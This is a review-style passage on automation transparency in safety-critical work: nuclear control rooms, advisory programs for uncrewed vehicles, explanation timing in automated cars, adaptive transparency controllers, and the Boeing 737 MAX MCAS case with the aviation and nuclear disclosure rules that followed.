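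Transparency helped in both experiments. Crews responded faster to small and large disturbances, detected more deviations in the plant, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing all the steps of a start-up. They also rated their tasks as less complex. Their ratings of their own situation awareness did not change in the first experiment. In the second, these ratings improved when the spoken messages stated both what equipment had failed and why, but not when they stated only what had failed. This is some evidence that answering the "why" question helps operators.

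The third experiment used a different kind of automation, which carried out procedures across the whole plant. Crews monitored it during a cold start-up and stepped in when it was interrupted. The transparent displays were two additional screens that showed the current part of the automated sequence, any alerts, upcoming actions, and a history of earlier ones. Without these screens, crews had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings.

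The crews with the extra screens did no better at achieving their goals, and their workload and situation awareness were no different. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. The screens listed the coming actions, which told the crews what the automation would do, and showed the steps of the sequence, which told them at least part of how. Knowing what the automation would do next was evidently not enough to help them supervise the plant.

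Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to automation that acts as an agent. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the displays may have been the problem, because the crews had to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and the separate screens drew their attention. The third experiment changed both the type of automation and how its activity was displayed, so the results can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Testing a display that shows the agent's actions beside the affected components would help decide between them.

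In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment, evidently the third of these, to show that disclosure can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. The crews did not report a higher workload, so the results fit distraction better than overload.

### Misuse and disuse

Operators can accept automation's advice when it is wrong, which is called misuse, or reject it when it is right, which is called disuse. Misuse tends to occur with automation that has usually been right, because operators check it less, and disuse with automation that has often been wrong.

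In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether transparency prevents these mistakes. They gave 193 people a version of the Recommender task, in which a program proposes one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. Each person completed 120 missions with a program that was 65% or 90% reliable. All participants saw how the program rated the two vehicles. Half also saw which conditions, such as thunderstorms, the program had taken into account and how much it had adjusted its figures for each.

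Participants had to decide whether to accept the proposal and whether the information behind it was accurate. The second question was useful because the program could overlook a storm and still propose the better vehicle. A participant who accepted such a proposal without noticing the error made the right choice without understanding the program's reasoning.

With the fuller display, participants accepted 94% of the correct proposals, compared with 88% for those with the simpler display. Their correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18, and they reported a slightly lower workload. Participants with the simpler display did significantly worse when the program was less reliable, but those with the fuller display did about equally well with either program. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the additional disuse that a less reliable program causes.

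This conclusion is slightly too strong. To count as handling a correct proposal correctly, participants had to both accept it and judge its information correctly. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people who would have accepted the proposal anyway but were now better at spotting errors in the program's information, which is a benefit but not a reduction in disuse.

Transparency did not reduce misuse of the more reliable program. Participants accepted 35% of its wrong proposals with the fuller display and 33% with the simpler one. Participants who used the less reliable program with the fuller display accepted only 24%. They could evidently use the display to find errors, so those with the more reliable program may have looked at it less carefully. Gegoff and colleagues favor this explanation, but they did not track participants' eyes, so they cannot rule out that people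 looked at the information without understanding it.

A short calculation shows why researchers should report the two mistakes separately. The table assumes 100 missions in which 90 proposals are right and 10 are wrong. The first two rows use the experiment's average results for right proposals and, for wrong proposals, its results from the more reliable program. They count every right proposal that participants handled incorrectly as a rejection. The other two rows are hypothetical: in one, the operator accepts only 24% of wrong proposals, and in the other, the operator becomes six percentage points more likely to accept any proposal, right or wrong.

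| Case | Right proposals rejected | Wrong proposals accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler display | 10.8 | 3.3 | 85.9 |
| Fuller display | 5.4 | 3.5 | 91.1 |
| Both mistakes become rarer | 5.4 | 2.4 | 92.2 |
| Operator only agrees more | 5.4 | 3.9 | 90.7 |

Overall accuracy improves by about five or six points in all three cases. Because wrong advice is rare, an operator who has only started accepting more advice scores almost as well as one who has become better at catching errors. The difference matters if accepting wrong advice can cause a collision and rejecting right advice only wastes fuel.

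Transparency can reduce both mistakes. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. Telling people to be more careful may not achieve this. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, some participants, whenever their trust seemed inappropriate, received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make their use of the automation more accurate, but a more transparent display did.

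### When more agreement is useful

People sometimes follow a system's advice too rarely. Pharmer and colleagues studied this with a simulated ship that participants had to steer away from another vessel. A program called Caskade advised them whether to turn left or right. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues, a similar program was right 87% of the time, but participants followed its advice only 71% of the time. They followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right, which agreed with the maritime rule of passing behind the other ship, but only 63% of those to turn left. The two ships passed more than twice as far apart when participants followed the advice as when they did not.

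In the first of two new experiments, 72 students learned before they started that Caskade considered the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the maneuver and the collision rules. They followed its advice more often and got better results than participants in the earlier experiment. Pharmer and colleagues attribute this to the explanation.

Another possible reason is that the researchers had changed the advice as well as the explanation, because the earlier program had not considered the collision rules. Participants had been most reluctant to follow advice that broke the rules, so they might have followed advice that took the rules into account even without an explanation. To find out, the researchers would need to give the new program to two groups and explain it to only one.

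In the second experiment, Caskade displayed its confidence to half the participants, but this had no benefit. Participants followed its advice less often on difficult problems, where it made more mistakes. The researchers had expected them to follow it more often, since people might need help most when a problem is hard. In both experiments, participants who said they trusted Caskade more were only slightly more likely to follow its advice, so a display that increases trust may not change what operators do.

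### When the automation fails

Operators can reject wrong advice, but some automation acts without asking, and they have to notice when it fails and take over. Hiding such automation makes sense only if it never needs their help. Skraaning and colleagues point out that electronic stability control silently corrects a car's loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to tell drivers how it works while it is doing so. Boeing took the same approach to MCAS on the 737 MAX, presuming it would work reliably in the background. When a faulty sensor activated the system, pilots had no information about what it was trying to do.

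Transparency may also change how often operators check for failures. In an experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues describe, airline pilots acted as ground operators and used NASA's planner to divert aircraft. They checked its proposals less when the display was more transparent. Fewer checks save time if the display already shows what the pilots would have looked up, but they are dangerous if a convincing explanation replaces a check that would have revealed an error. Counting checks isn't enough to tell which happened, so an experiment also needs to include some wrong proposals to see whether operators catch them.

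*Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, examined what people look for after a failure. Participants supervised a program that routed drones around crewed aircraft near an airport. They worked under time pressure and could call on many kinds of information, of which they found the predicted closest distance between a drone and an aircraft the most useful. That distance is a projected outcome, which shows a supervisor whether there is a problem but not how the program chose the route.

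When the routing failed, operators usually wanted more information. They looked for changes in the constraints on the route and for details of the program's search, to understand the failure and decide what to do. One type of algorithm tries points at random and connects them into a branching tree of possible routes. Zou suggests that this tree was useful because it showed operators which regions were probably free of conflicts. They could use it as a starting point for their own solution even though the program had failed.

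*Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) reports a survey of air traffic controllers and drone experts whose opinions are consistent with this. They generally preferred information about the situation and the system's actions during normal operations, but considered information about its inner workings more valuable after a failure. The supervision experiment is better evidence because it recorded what participants used, while the survey shows only what people expect to need. However, using information does not prove that it led to a better decision.

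### Do people learn the task better?

Automation can make people worse at a task by taking away their practice, but it could also make them better if it leaves them time to learn and shows them how to do the task. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that could reveal either effect. In it, 128 people recruited online tried to find a hostile ship among six. It either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. About a quarter of all ship movements were random, so participants had to move several times and watch how the other ships responded. In earlier experiments without help, people had identified the hostile ship and its behavior correctly about half the time.

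An automated aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. For half the participants, it also displayed a reason based on the ship's recent movements. The researchers removed the aid at the end of the session to find out what the participants had learned.

The aid made people faster and more accurate, but Patton and colleagues report that the explanations had only limited effects on any aspect of performance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that explanations teach people the task. The explanations may have had little effect because participants were too busy to read them. Participants had to remember the movements of six ships, and text on the screen competed for their attention.

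People may learn more when studying the system is their only task. In another of Zou's experiments, 40 staff and students at Delft tried to understand one of two route-finding algorithms. They could add and remove obstacles on a map and watch the route change. The display first showed only the route and the region the algorithm was allowed to search. It then added, in steps, the grid or points the algorithm used, the points it had explored, the tree of possible routes, and an animation of the search. At each step, participants answered the same eight questions.

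The average share of correct answers rose from 32% to 54% for the algorithm that searched a grid and from 47% to 63% for the one that used random points. Participants' confidence also rose, to 75 and 73 out of 100, so they were still more confident than their results justified. Zou also found that people could become more confused when an algorithm behaved unexpectedly and the additional information did not explain why.

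Zou attributes the improvement to the information added at each step. But everyone saw the steps in the same order and had five attempts at the same questions, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A comparison group that spent the same time with only the first display would show how much practice contributed.

One question, whether the algorithm would always find the same path in the same situation, came close to testing anticipation. Among the 20 people who studied the random algorithm, 12 answered correctly with the first display and 18 with the second, which showed the random points. Several had relied on their expectations and had not noticed that the route changed when they ran the algorithm again. Seeing the points corrected their mental model, but it taught them that they could not predict the exact route.

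### Has anyone tested prediction?

Researchers usually study anticipation with tests of situation awareness. In one, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they pause the simulation, hide the displays and ask the operator about the situation; some questions can be about the future. In another, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own awareness.

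When people planned missions for helicopters and drones, transparency improved their SAGAT scores but not their SART ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The nuclear crews' higher ratings in the second simulator experiment also came from SART, so the same doubt applies to them.

Nine of the 17 studies in the review measured situation awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues report a separate result for projection in only one of them, in which participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. More transparency improved the participants' comprehension and projection. Other experiments with this type of robot found no effect on situation awareness.

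Even a question about the future may not test whether people can predict what the automation will do. For example, "Which way will the robot turn?" is about the robot's next action, but "Will the squad be late?" is not. An overall awareness score may also rise because people have noticed more of what is already on the screen, even if they can't predict the automation any better.

The newer experiments do not fill this gap. Gegoff and colleagues measured whether people judged proposals correctly, and Pharmer and colleagues measured how often people followed advice and how far apart the ships passed. Patton and colleagues had participants identify a ship, not predict which one the aid would highlight. Caskade gave its advice 16 seconds into each scenario, so the researchers could easily have tested prediction directly by stopping the simulation just before that and asking participants which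 way it would recommend turning.

The claim that answering the three questions makes automation predictable therefore has little direct experimental support. Operators' performance does not show whether they can predict the system. People can respond faster to a disturbance because they notice it sooner, and the nuclear crews in the third experiment did no better at running the plant even though they could read the agent's next actions from a list.

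A direct test would also have to correct for easy guesses, such as always expecting an autopilot to level off. One way to do this is

skill = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common action. With a baseline of 70%, a pilot who is correct 70% of the time has a skill of 0, and one who is correct 85% of the time has a skill of 0.5. Researchers would need to calculate this separately for actions the display has announced and for situations it has not mentioned.

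## When should the answers be given, and how much should they say?

Organizations often bring in automation because their operators have too much to do, so those operators may have no time to read the automation's answers when they matter most. The human factors researcher Christopher Miller sees this as a fundamental problem with giving the answers while the system is acting. Any attention that operators give to the answers is attention they can't give to the rest of their job. Sometimes the answers can't arrive in time, for example when an enemy jams a drone's radio link or the machine is far out in space.

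### Moving the answers to a quieter time

In 2018, Miller proposed "displaced transparency", in which operators would get much of the information before the action, through training and planning, or after it, through debriefing. In his example, a supervisor and a subordinate plan a reconnaissance mission. The subordinate will take an hour to reach the search area and then search for an hour. If it has found a target by then, it will monitor the target for another hour. Otherwise, it will head for the exit point.

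After 45 minutes without a message, the supervisor still knows roughly where the subordinate is, why it is travelling, and that it will start searching in 15 minutes. If the subordinate later reports only that it is monitoring, the supervisor can conclude that it found a target. The plan includes a condition as well as a list of actions, so the supervisor can use it to predict more than one course of events.

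Miller's evidence comes mostly from human teams. He cites a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli of 46 samples and 2,136 people, which found that debriefing improved effectiveness by about 25% on average, or 0.67 standard deviations. He also notes that good teams in high-stakes work often communicate less than poor ones, presumably because their members already share a mental model. To explain the mechanism, he borrows model reconciliation from Chakraborti and colleagues, arguing that if planning has already corrected the operator's model, less remains to be explained during the mission.

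None of this shows that people learn as much from a machine's account of its last mission as from a colleague's. Colleagues in a debriefing can question each other and agree to act differently next time, but many automated systems cannot. Miller predicted that debriefing would help people anticipate a teammate's behavior even in unforeseen situations, but he had not yet run the experiments.

Operators also cannot learn the system's current state from training or planning. The crew over Atlanta could not have learned from a briefing that the captain had just pushed the knob. If a drone departs from its plan while the link is down, its supervisor will still believe it is following the plan, and a debriefing will come too late to correct the action. Displacement therefore works best for rules, goals and priorities that stay the same each time. The display still has to show the current state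 and any departure from the plan.

### Answers on request

Giving answers only when the operator asks for them also saves attention. *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat interface through which operators can ask about an autonomous vehicle's plan, objectives, past activities and progress. In one example from *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), an operator asks what an underwater vehicle is doing and learns that it is on its way to a waypoint, with about 15 minutes left.

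The answers to "why" questions can change during a mission. When the operator first asks why the vehicle is spiraling up, the interface answers with medium confidence that it may be getting a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth of 5 meters. When the operator asks again later, only the GPS fix remains, with high confidence. When the vehicle is not getting a GPS fix, the operator can ask why and learn that its rules forbid one on this part of the route.

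To produce these answers, the researchers had an expert watch mission recordings and explain the vehicle's behavior aloud, then turned the explanations into a decision tree. When an operator asks "why", the program compares the tree with the mission's status and history, finds the reasons that fit, and estimates a probability for each. It labels a reason as high confidence if its probability is above 80%, medium from 40% to 80%, and low below 40%.

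This method works with any control software because it does not depend on how the software reaches its decisions. It relies instead on the expert's understanding of the vehicle, so the why-answers are only as good as that understanding. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expect the answers to suit operators well because the expert comes from the same group of users. However, an explanation can match what operators already believe and still be wrong.

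*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, 2018) found in an online study with operators that the best explanations gave several possible reasons in few words. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues) reports evidence that the chat interface, combined with visual indicators, can help operators maintain situation awareness.

People may not ask, however. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) put 30 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes asked them to take over. On one drive, a small robot told them both what was happening and why. On the other, it told them only what was happening, and they could say "more information" up to twice per event. Nine of the 30 never asked, and only three asked about more than four events.

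Drivers rated the on-request robot as more natural and quicker to respond, and their takeover times did not differ significantly between the two versions. But everyone had the fuller version first, so by the second drive they had more practice and knew what sort of reasons to expect. The experiment suggests that drivers can manage without hearing every reason, at least once they have heard some.

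A more serious problem is that operators have to realize there is something to ask about. The Atlanta crew thought the autopilot was following the radio beam, so they had no reason to question it. Miller notes more generally that people may not seek an explanation if they wrongly assume that they and their teammate understand the situation in the same way. The chat interface partly avoids this problem by sending messages about key events, such as faults, without waiting for a question, but it only does so for events its designers thought to include.

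### Letting the operator choose the detail

The right amount of detail depends partly on the system. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two programs direct simulated traffic. Both displays marked the other aircraft that the program treated as relevant to a selected one. One program, Hawk, follows rules and does not plan beyond its next instruction. The other, Falcon, plans routes for many aircraft together, and its display also showed these plans. The controllers saw the benefit of complete plans, but one called them "a lot to interpret".

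Hawk's simpler display was sometimes enough for the controllers to spot a mistake. Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, and the controllers saw at once that the 12-knot difference was too small to matter. Falcon is more complicated and also has a fuller display, so these sessions cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the display.

Operators might be the best judges of how much information they need. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* with the Recommender, the program that proposes one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. They reasoned that people who choose to see more information expect it to be valuable, and would therefore study it more carefully.

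In their first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. For 100 missions the researchers chose the display, mixing 50 sparse and 50 full ones at random. For the other 50, the students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and chose its display before they saw the Recommender's advice.

The students chose the full display for 39% of these missions. Twelve students never chose it, and four always did. Students tended to choose it for missions that looked harder, which had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. A larger financial penalty for mistakes did not significantly affect their choice.

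Students accepted 88% of correct proposals with the sparse display, 92% with the full one, and 91% when they could choose. But they did not become significantly better at rejecting wrong proposals or at telling good advice from bad. They also reported a higher workload in the part of the experiment where they had to choose.

The second experiment, with 88 students, removed the six-second preview and gave each type of display its own block of 50 missions. In the block with a choice, students started with the sparse display and could add the rest with a click at any time. They did so on 43% of missions, and 21 students never did. They again used the advice no more accurately than with either fixed display.

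The fixed full display did not significantly improve students' ability to tell good advice from bad in these two experiments, so letting them choose it could hardly have helped much. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their experiments, the full display did improve this ability because people accepted more correct advice, though they did not reject more wrong advice.

The students may also have chosen the full display for the wrong reason. They wanted more detail when a mission looked difficult, but the detail is most valuable when the advice is wrong, which can happen on an easy mission too. In the first experiment they had to choose before seeing the advice, so they could not base the choice on whether it looked suspicious. In the second they saw the advice first, but still did not catch significantly more errors.

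Letting people choose when to see information may still save time. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who requested information as they needed it decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, with similar accuracy. The people who could choose requested the extra information on 68% of trials. All these results come from people with little else to do, so busy experts might choose differently.

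### Letting the system choose

An overloaded operator may be unable to judge how much information to ask for, so some researchers want the system to adjust the amount automatically. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that the effect of an explanation depends on when people receive it, because their attention and sense of control fluctuate. For autonomous ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes adjusting the detail, timing and form of explanations to the operator's state and the risk. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, a review of 14 studies by Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, found a shift from fixed, high transparency toward adaptive transparency.

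Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built and tested such a controller in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. Participants in a simulated mission had to search 15 buildings as quickly as possible, wearing light or heavy armor. A search took 3 seconds in light armor and 7 in heavy. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and meeting them in light armor added 20 seconds. A robot inspected each building first and recommended which armor to wear, and was right 70% of the time.

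At low transparency, participants saw only the robot's finding and its recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had measured, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building. The images were worth having, because following a recommendation of light armor without checking it would cost, on average,

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

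Heavy armor always adds 7 seconds, so a participant who could not check the robot's advice would do better to ignore it. Participants who trusted the robot too much therefore lost a lot of time when it recommended light armor.

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when the important facts are hidden. It has four parts:

- The hidden states are the participant's trust and workload, each either high or low, which makes four combinations.
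- The observations are whether the participant agrees with the robot and how long the decision takes.
- The actions combine the robot's recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and the level of transparency. The controller can choose only the transparency.
- The reward is the time lost, as a negative number.

Akash and colleagues estimated how each action changes trust and workload, using data from 196 people who had done the task with fixed levels of transparency. In the resulting model, a person with high trust agrees with the robot 98% of the time, and a person with low trust disagrees more than 99% of the time. A response faster than about 1.2 seconds suggests low workload.

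After each building, the controller updates its belief b, which is the probability it gives to each state:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ the new one, a the action and o the observation. The sum runs over the old states and predicts the new state from the action, and P(o | s′) then adjusts this prediction to fit what the participant did. Suppose the controller predicts high trust with a probability of 80%, but the participant rejects the recommendation. The probability of high trust becomes

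0.8 × 0.021 ÷ (0.8 × 0.021 + 0.2 × 0.997) = 8%

A single rejection almost reverses the model's estimate of trust. The estimate therefore reflects little more than whether the person agreed with the latest recommendation, and it may differ from how the person feels about the robot.

The total reward is a weighted sum:

R = ζ × R(decision) + (1 − ζ) × R(response)

R(decision) is minus the expected number of seconds lost to searching and injury, and R(response) is minus the seconds spent deciding. The designer sets ζ between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to correct decisions. For each level of transparency, the controller estimates the long-run reward in every state and averages these estimates, weighted by its belief about the current state. It then picks the level with the highest average.

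With ζ at 0.5, the controller never showed the thermal images, because they slowed participants down too much. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed the images when a participant's trust was very likely to be high, to stop the participant from accepting bad advice.

Akash and colleagues tested the controller on two new groups of 100 and 97 people. Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions but slow responses. The controller's results fell between those of fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, and came closer to fixed high transparency as ζ increased. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions but took longer than with fixed medium transparency.

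The controller let the designer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, but it did not improve on fixed transparency in both at once. A designer could also get a compromise by showing the images for a random selection of buildings. The controller would have to do better than random selection before one could conclude that its estimates of trust and workload are useful.

The model also assumes that trust and workload do not affect each other. It was built with data from people who saw the same level of transparency throughout a mission, whereas the controller could change the level from one building to the next. A display that changes this way gives the operator another piece of automation to understand. If the thermal images disappear, the operator may not know whether the camera has failed or the controller has left them out.

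### Before or after the action?

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given before and after an action. Thirty-two people each took four drives in a simulated car that did all the driving. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand, with messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained within a second after acting. On the fourth, it explained what it intended to do and then asked for permission.

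Du and colleagues' participants reported the most trust when the explanation came before the action. They also preferred this to having no explanation and to giving permission. Timing made no significant difference to anxiety or workload. Average trust across the drives with explanations before the action and those with explanations after it was no higher than without any explanation, so explaining increased trust only when it came before the action.

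Each drive also had different events, such as an oversized vehicle blocking the road on one and a truck stopping abruptly on another, which may explain some of the difference. Participants rated how predictable the car was in the trust questionnaire, but nobody tested whether they could predict what it would do.

An explanation after the event may still improve understanding. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers heard the reason for a takeover request afterwards. Their trust did not increase significantly, but they felt they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better. This is roughly what Miller would expect from a debriefing, although feeling that you understand a system is weaker evidence of understanding than being able to predict its behavior.

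Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested a shorter delay in *When2Talk*. Forty-one people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode as passengers in a simulated driverless car. On some rides, the car announced every event immediately. On the others, it followed a preset scheme, announcing an emergency vehicle immediately, delaying two messages by 20 seconds, and leaving out three.

The delayed messages, about a blocked drop-off point and a later arrival time, came while passengers were using a phone. On a seven-point scale, the delay reduced the sense of interruption from 4.3 to 2.5 for the drop-off point and from 4.0 to 2.6 for the arrival time. Passengers found the messages about as useful with the delay as without it. Interruption ratings for the emergency-vehicle message, which was identical on both kinds of ride, differed by about half a point, so these reductions are well above the noise in the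 ratings.

A message can wait if the information will still be useful later. An operator who has to prepare for an action, or might want to stop it, needs to hear about it beforehand. But people tend to want explanations most when they are likely to be busy. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites a study on real roads by Kim and colleagues, in which people preferred getting explanations in critical and risky traffic to getting information continuously. Passengers are free to listen at such moments, but an operator may have to take over. One compromise, which some of Hamid and colleagues' passengers suggested, is a brief acknowledgment at the time and the details later.

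### When to say nothing

If automation is reliable and never needs help, as with electronic stability control, the operator may be better off not hearing about it. This is the argument for seeing-through transparency. Drivers who get frequent messages about routine corrections could also learn to ignore the important ones.

The passengers in the simulated driverless car gave this argument some support. Hamid and colleagues left out three messages, about a pedestrian crossing the road, a work zone and a mild slowdown. Each omission reduced the passengers' sense of interruption by about two points. "I do not need narration for things that are already obvious," one passenger said. But the slowdown was the only event for which passengers considered silence significantly more appropriate than a message. The difference was not significant for the pedestrian and the work zone, which they could see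 through the windshield.

Some passengers wanted confirmation that the car had noticed. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Even when a pedestrian steps out in plain view, a passenger learns from "Pedestrian ahead" that the car has detected the pedestrian. The less people had trusted automated vehicles before the experiment, the less they tended to like the scheme with fewer messages.

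Silence is reassuring only if the system would have reported a problem. Suppose that something goes wrong on one trip in 100, and the system detects and reports 90% of these problems. After a silent trip, the chance of an unreported problem is

0.01 × 0.1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) = 0.1%

If the system reports only 20% of its problems, the chance that something is wrong when it is silent is 0.8%, barely below the 1% the operator would assume without any reporting. Designers who want to keep a system quiet therefore need evidence that it can detect its own failures as well as that it rarely fails. MCAS activated because of a faulty sensor, so a warning that relied on the same sensor would not have helped.

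A system can also stay quiet about routine corrections and still report unusual ones. The autopilot of the China Airlines 747 could have made small adjustments silently, then warned the crew when it had used half of its available control to hold the aircraft straight. The crew would have learned of the problem while the autopilot could still cope with it. Operators can also be trained on a system that is silent in operation, but the training given to the crew of the first 737 MAX to crash did not cover MCAS.

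## What do safety rules require automation to disclose?

Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the new 737 MAX handle like an older aircraft. The MAX's larger, more efficient engines did not fit under the wings of its 1960s airframe, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher. According to Skraaning and colleagues, this made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during takeoff and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Training pilots on an aircraft with unfamiliar handling would have been expensive, so Boeing used software to hide the difference.

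### What MCAS did and what pilots knew

MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause. The pilot could turn the stabilizer back with thumb switches on the control column, but pulling the column back did not stop MCAS.

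On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the left sensor gave false readings. According to Barshi and colleagues, the trouble started before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on. Seconds later, alerts indicated that the left and right instruments were showing different altitudes and airspeeds. The 737 has separate computers for each pilot's displays, and the crew has to work out which side is wrong. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that the crew completed it.

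Retracting the flaps then armed MCAS, which began to push the nose down. The captain ordered the flaps partly out again and trimmed the nose back up. If the flaps had stayed out, the flight could have landed safely, but somebody raised them again, and the published transcript of the cockpit recording does not show why. MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the captain countered it with the thumb switch, but he never mentioned this to the first officer. When the captain handed over control, the first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

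Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a false sensor reading again activated MCAS. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

Neither the operations manual nor the training for pilots moving to the 737 MAX mentioned MCAS, and the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. They could not answer any of the three questions. They could not say what the aircraft was doing or would do next, because they did not know which system was moving the stabilizer. They did not know how it was doing this, so they could not tell that pulling back was useless. They also did not know why, and could hardly have suspected that MCAS was pushing the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading.

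Even so, the captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations, because he could undo each one after it happened. But he did not warn the first officer what to expect. Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of his own corrections, with the stick shaker constantly shaking his hands.

### A deliberate omission

Skraaning and colleagues classify MCAS as seeing-through automation and argue that Boeing chose to make it invisible. Early design documents included an MCAS failure light. Boeing later combined it with the failure light for the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then approved an emailed request to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. The minutes of one meeting include a warning of "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing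 emphasized that MCAS was new.

These documents are strong evidence that Boeing left MCAS out on purpose, but weaker evidence that it had a considered view of what pilots needed to know, because the minutes are about approval and training. Skraaning and colleagues mention another possible motive, that designers did not want to burden pilots with indications about systems they would never have to deal with, but concede that this is not well documented. The light in the early design would have shown only that MCAS had failed, not that it was active. In both accidents, MCAS was working as programmed but with false data.

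Opacity was one of several causes. MCAS also acted on a single sensor. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that even a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree, the sensors had been less prone to maintenance failures, and the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots. Barshi and colleagues' account of the Lion Air flight adds fear, a missing checklist and poor communication between the pilots. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020, it required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and required pilots to train on the system.

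The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the functions and failure modes of any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. Pilots may need different information. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which lets operators understand and predict automation, from traceability, which lets regulators and plant owners find out why it failed, and a rule can provide either one without the other.

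### Airliners: "predictable and unambiguous"

Section 25.1302 is the airworthiness rule that comes closest to requiring that crews be able to anticipate what automation will do. Europe adopted it in 2007, and the United States adopted nearly the same wording in 2013. It covers equipment that the crew of a large aircraft uses from their seats. Any behavior of this equipment that is relevant to operation must be "predictable and unambiguous". The crew must also be able to intervene and, where safety depends on it, see the effects of their own actions.

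Under the regulators' guidance, a trained crew should be able to tell what the system is doing and why, and should have enough information about what it will do in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely. The guidance covers the "what" and "why" questions directly, and the "how" question to the extent that the crew needs to know the mode.

The rule applies to the company seeking approval of a design. The company can show compliance by comparing the equipment with an approved design, by describing or analyzing it, or by having pilots try it in a mock-up, a simulator or an aircraft. These trials can reveal surprises, but the rule does not require anyone to ask the pilots what the equipment will do next, and it sets no minimum share of correct answers. It also does not require formal analysis, which the company could use to look for states in which the equipment looks the same to the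 pilot but responds differently.

MCAS also shows how a hidden function might escape such a rule. The rule covers equipment intended for the crew's use and behavior relevant to operation, so a manufacturer that expects a function to run unnoticed in the background could conclude that the rule doesn't cover it. The FAA can also approve a new version of an old aircraft partly under older standards, so a rule from 2013 does not automatically apply to every part of a later model. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing deliberately avoided closer examination by the FAA by presenting MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system.

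### Nuclear control rooms

The third revision of NUREG-0700 (2020), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for control-room interfaces, has a section on automation. The guidelines cover all three questions in some form, since they deal with showing operators the automation's goals, status, modes and failures, and how it is working.

The commission's staff use NUREG-0700 to review designs. It does not bind plant owners directly, and an applicant can justify a different solution. Reviewers can check an interface against the guidelines item by item, but a display may satisfy every item without helping operators. In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, listing the automation's upcoming actions did not help the crews.

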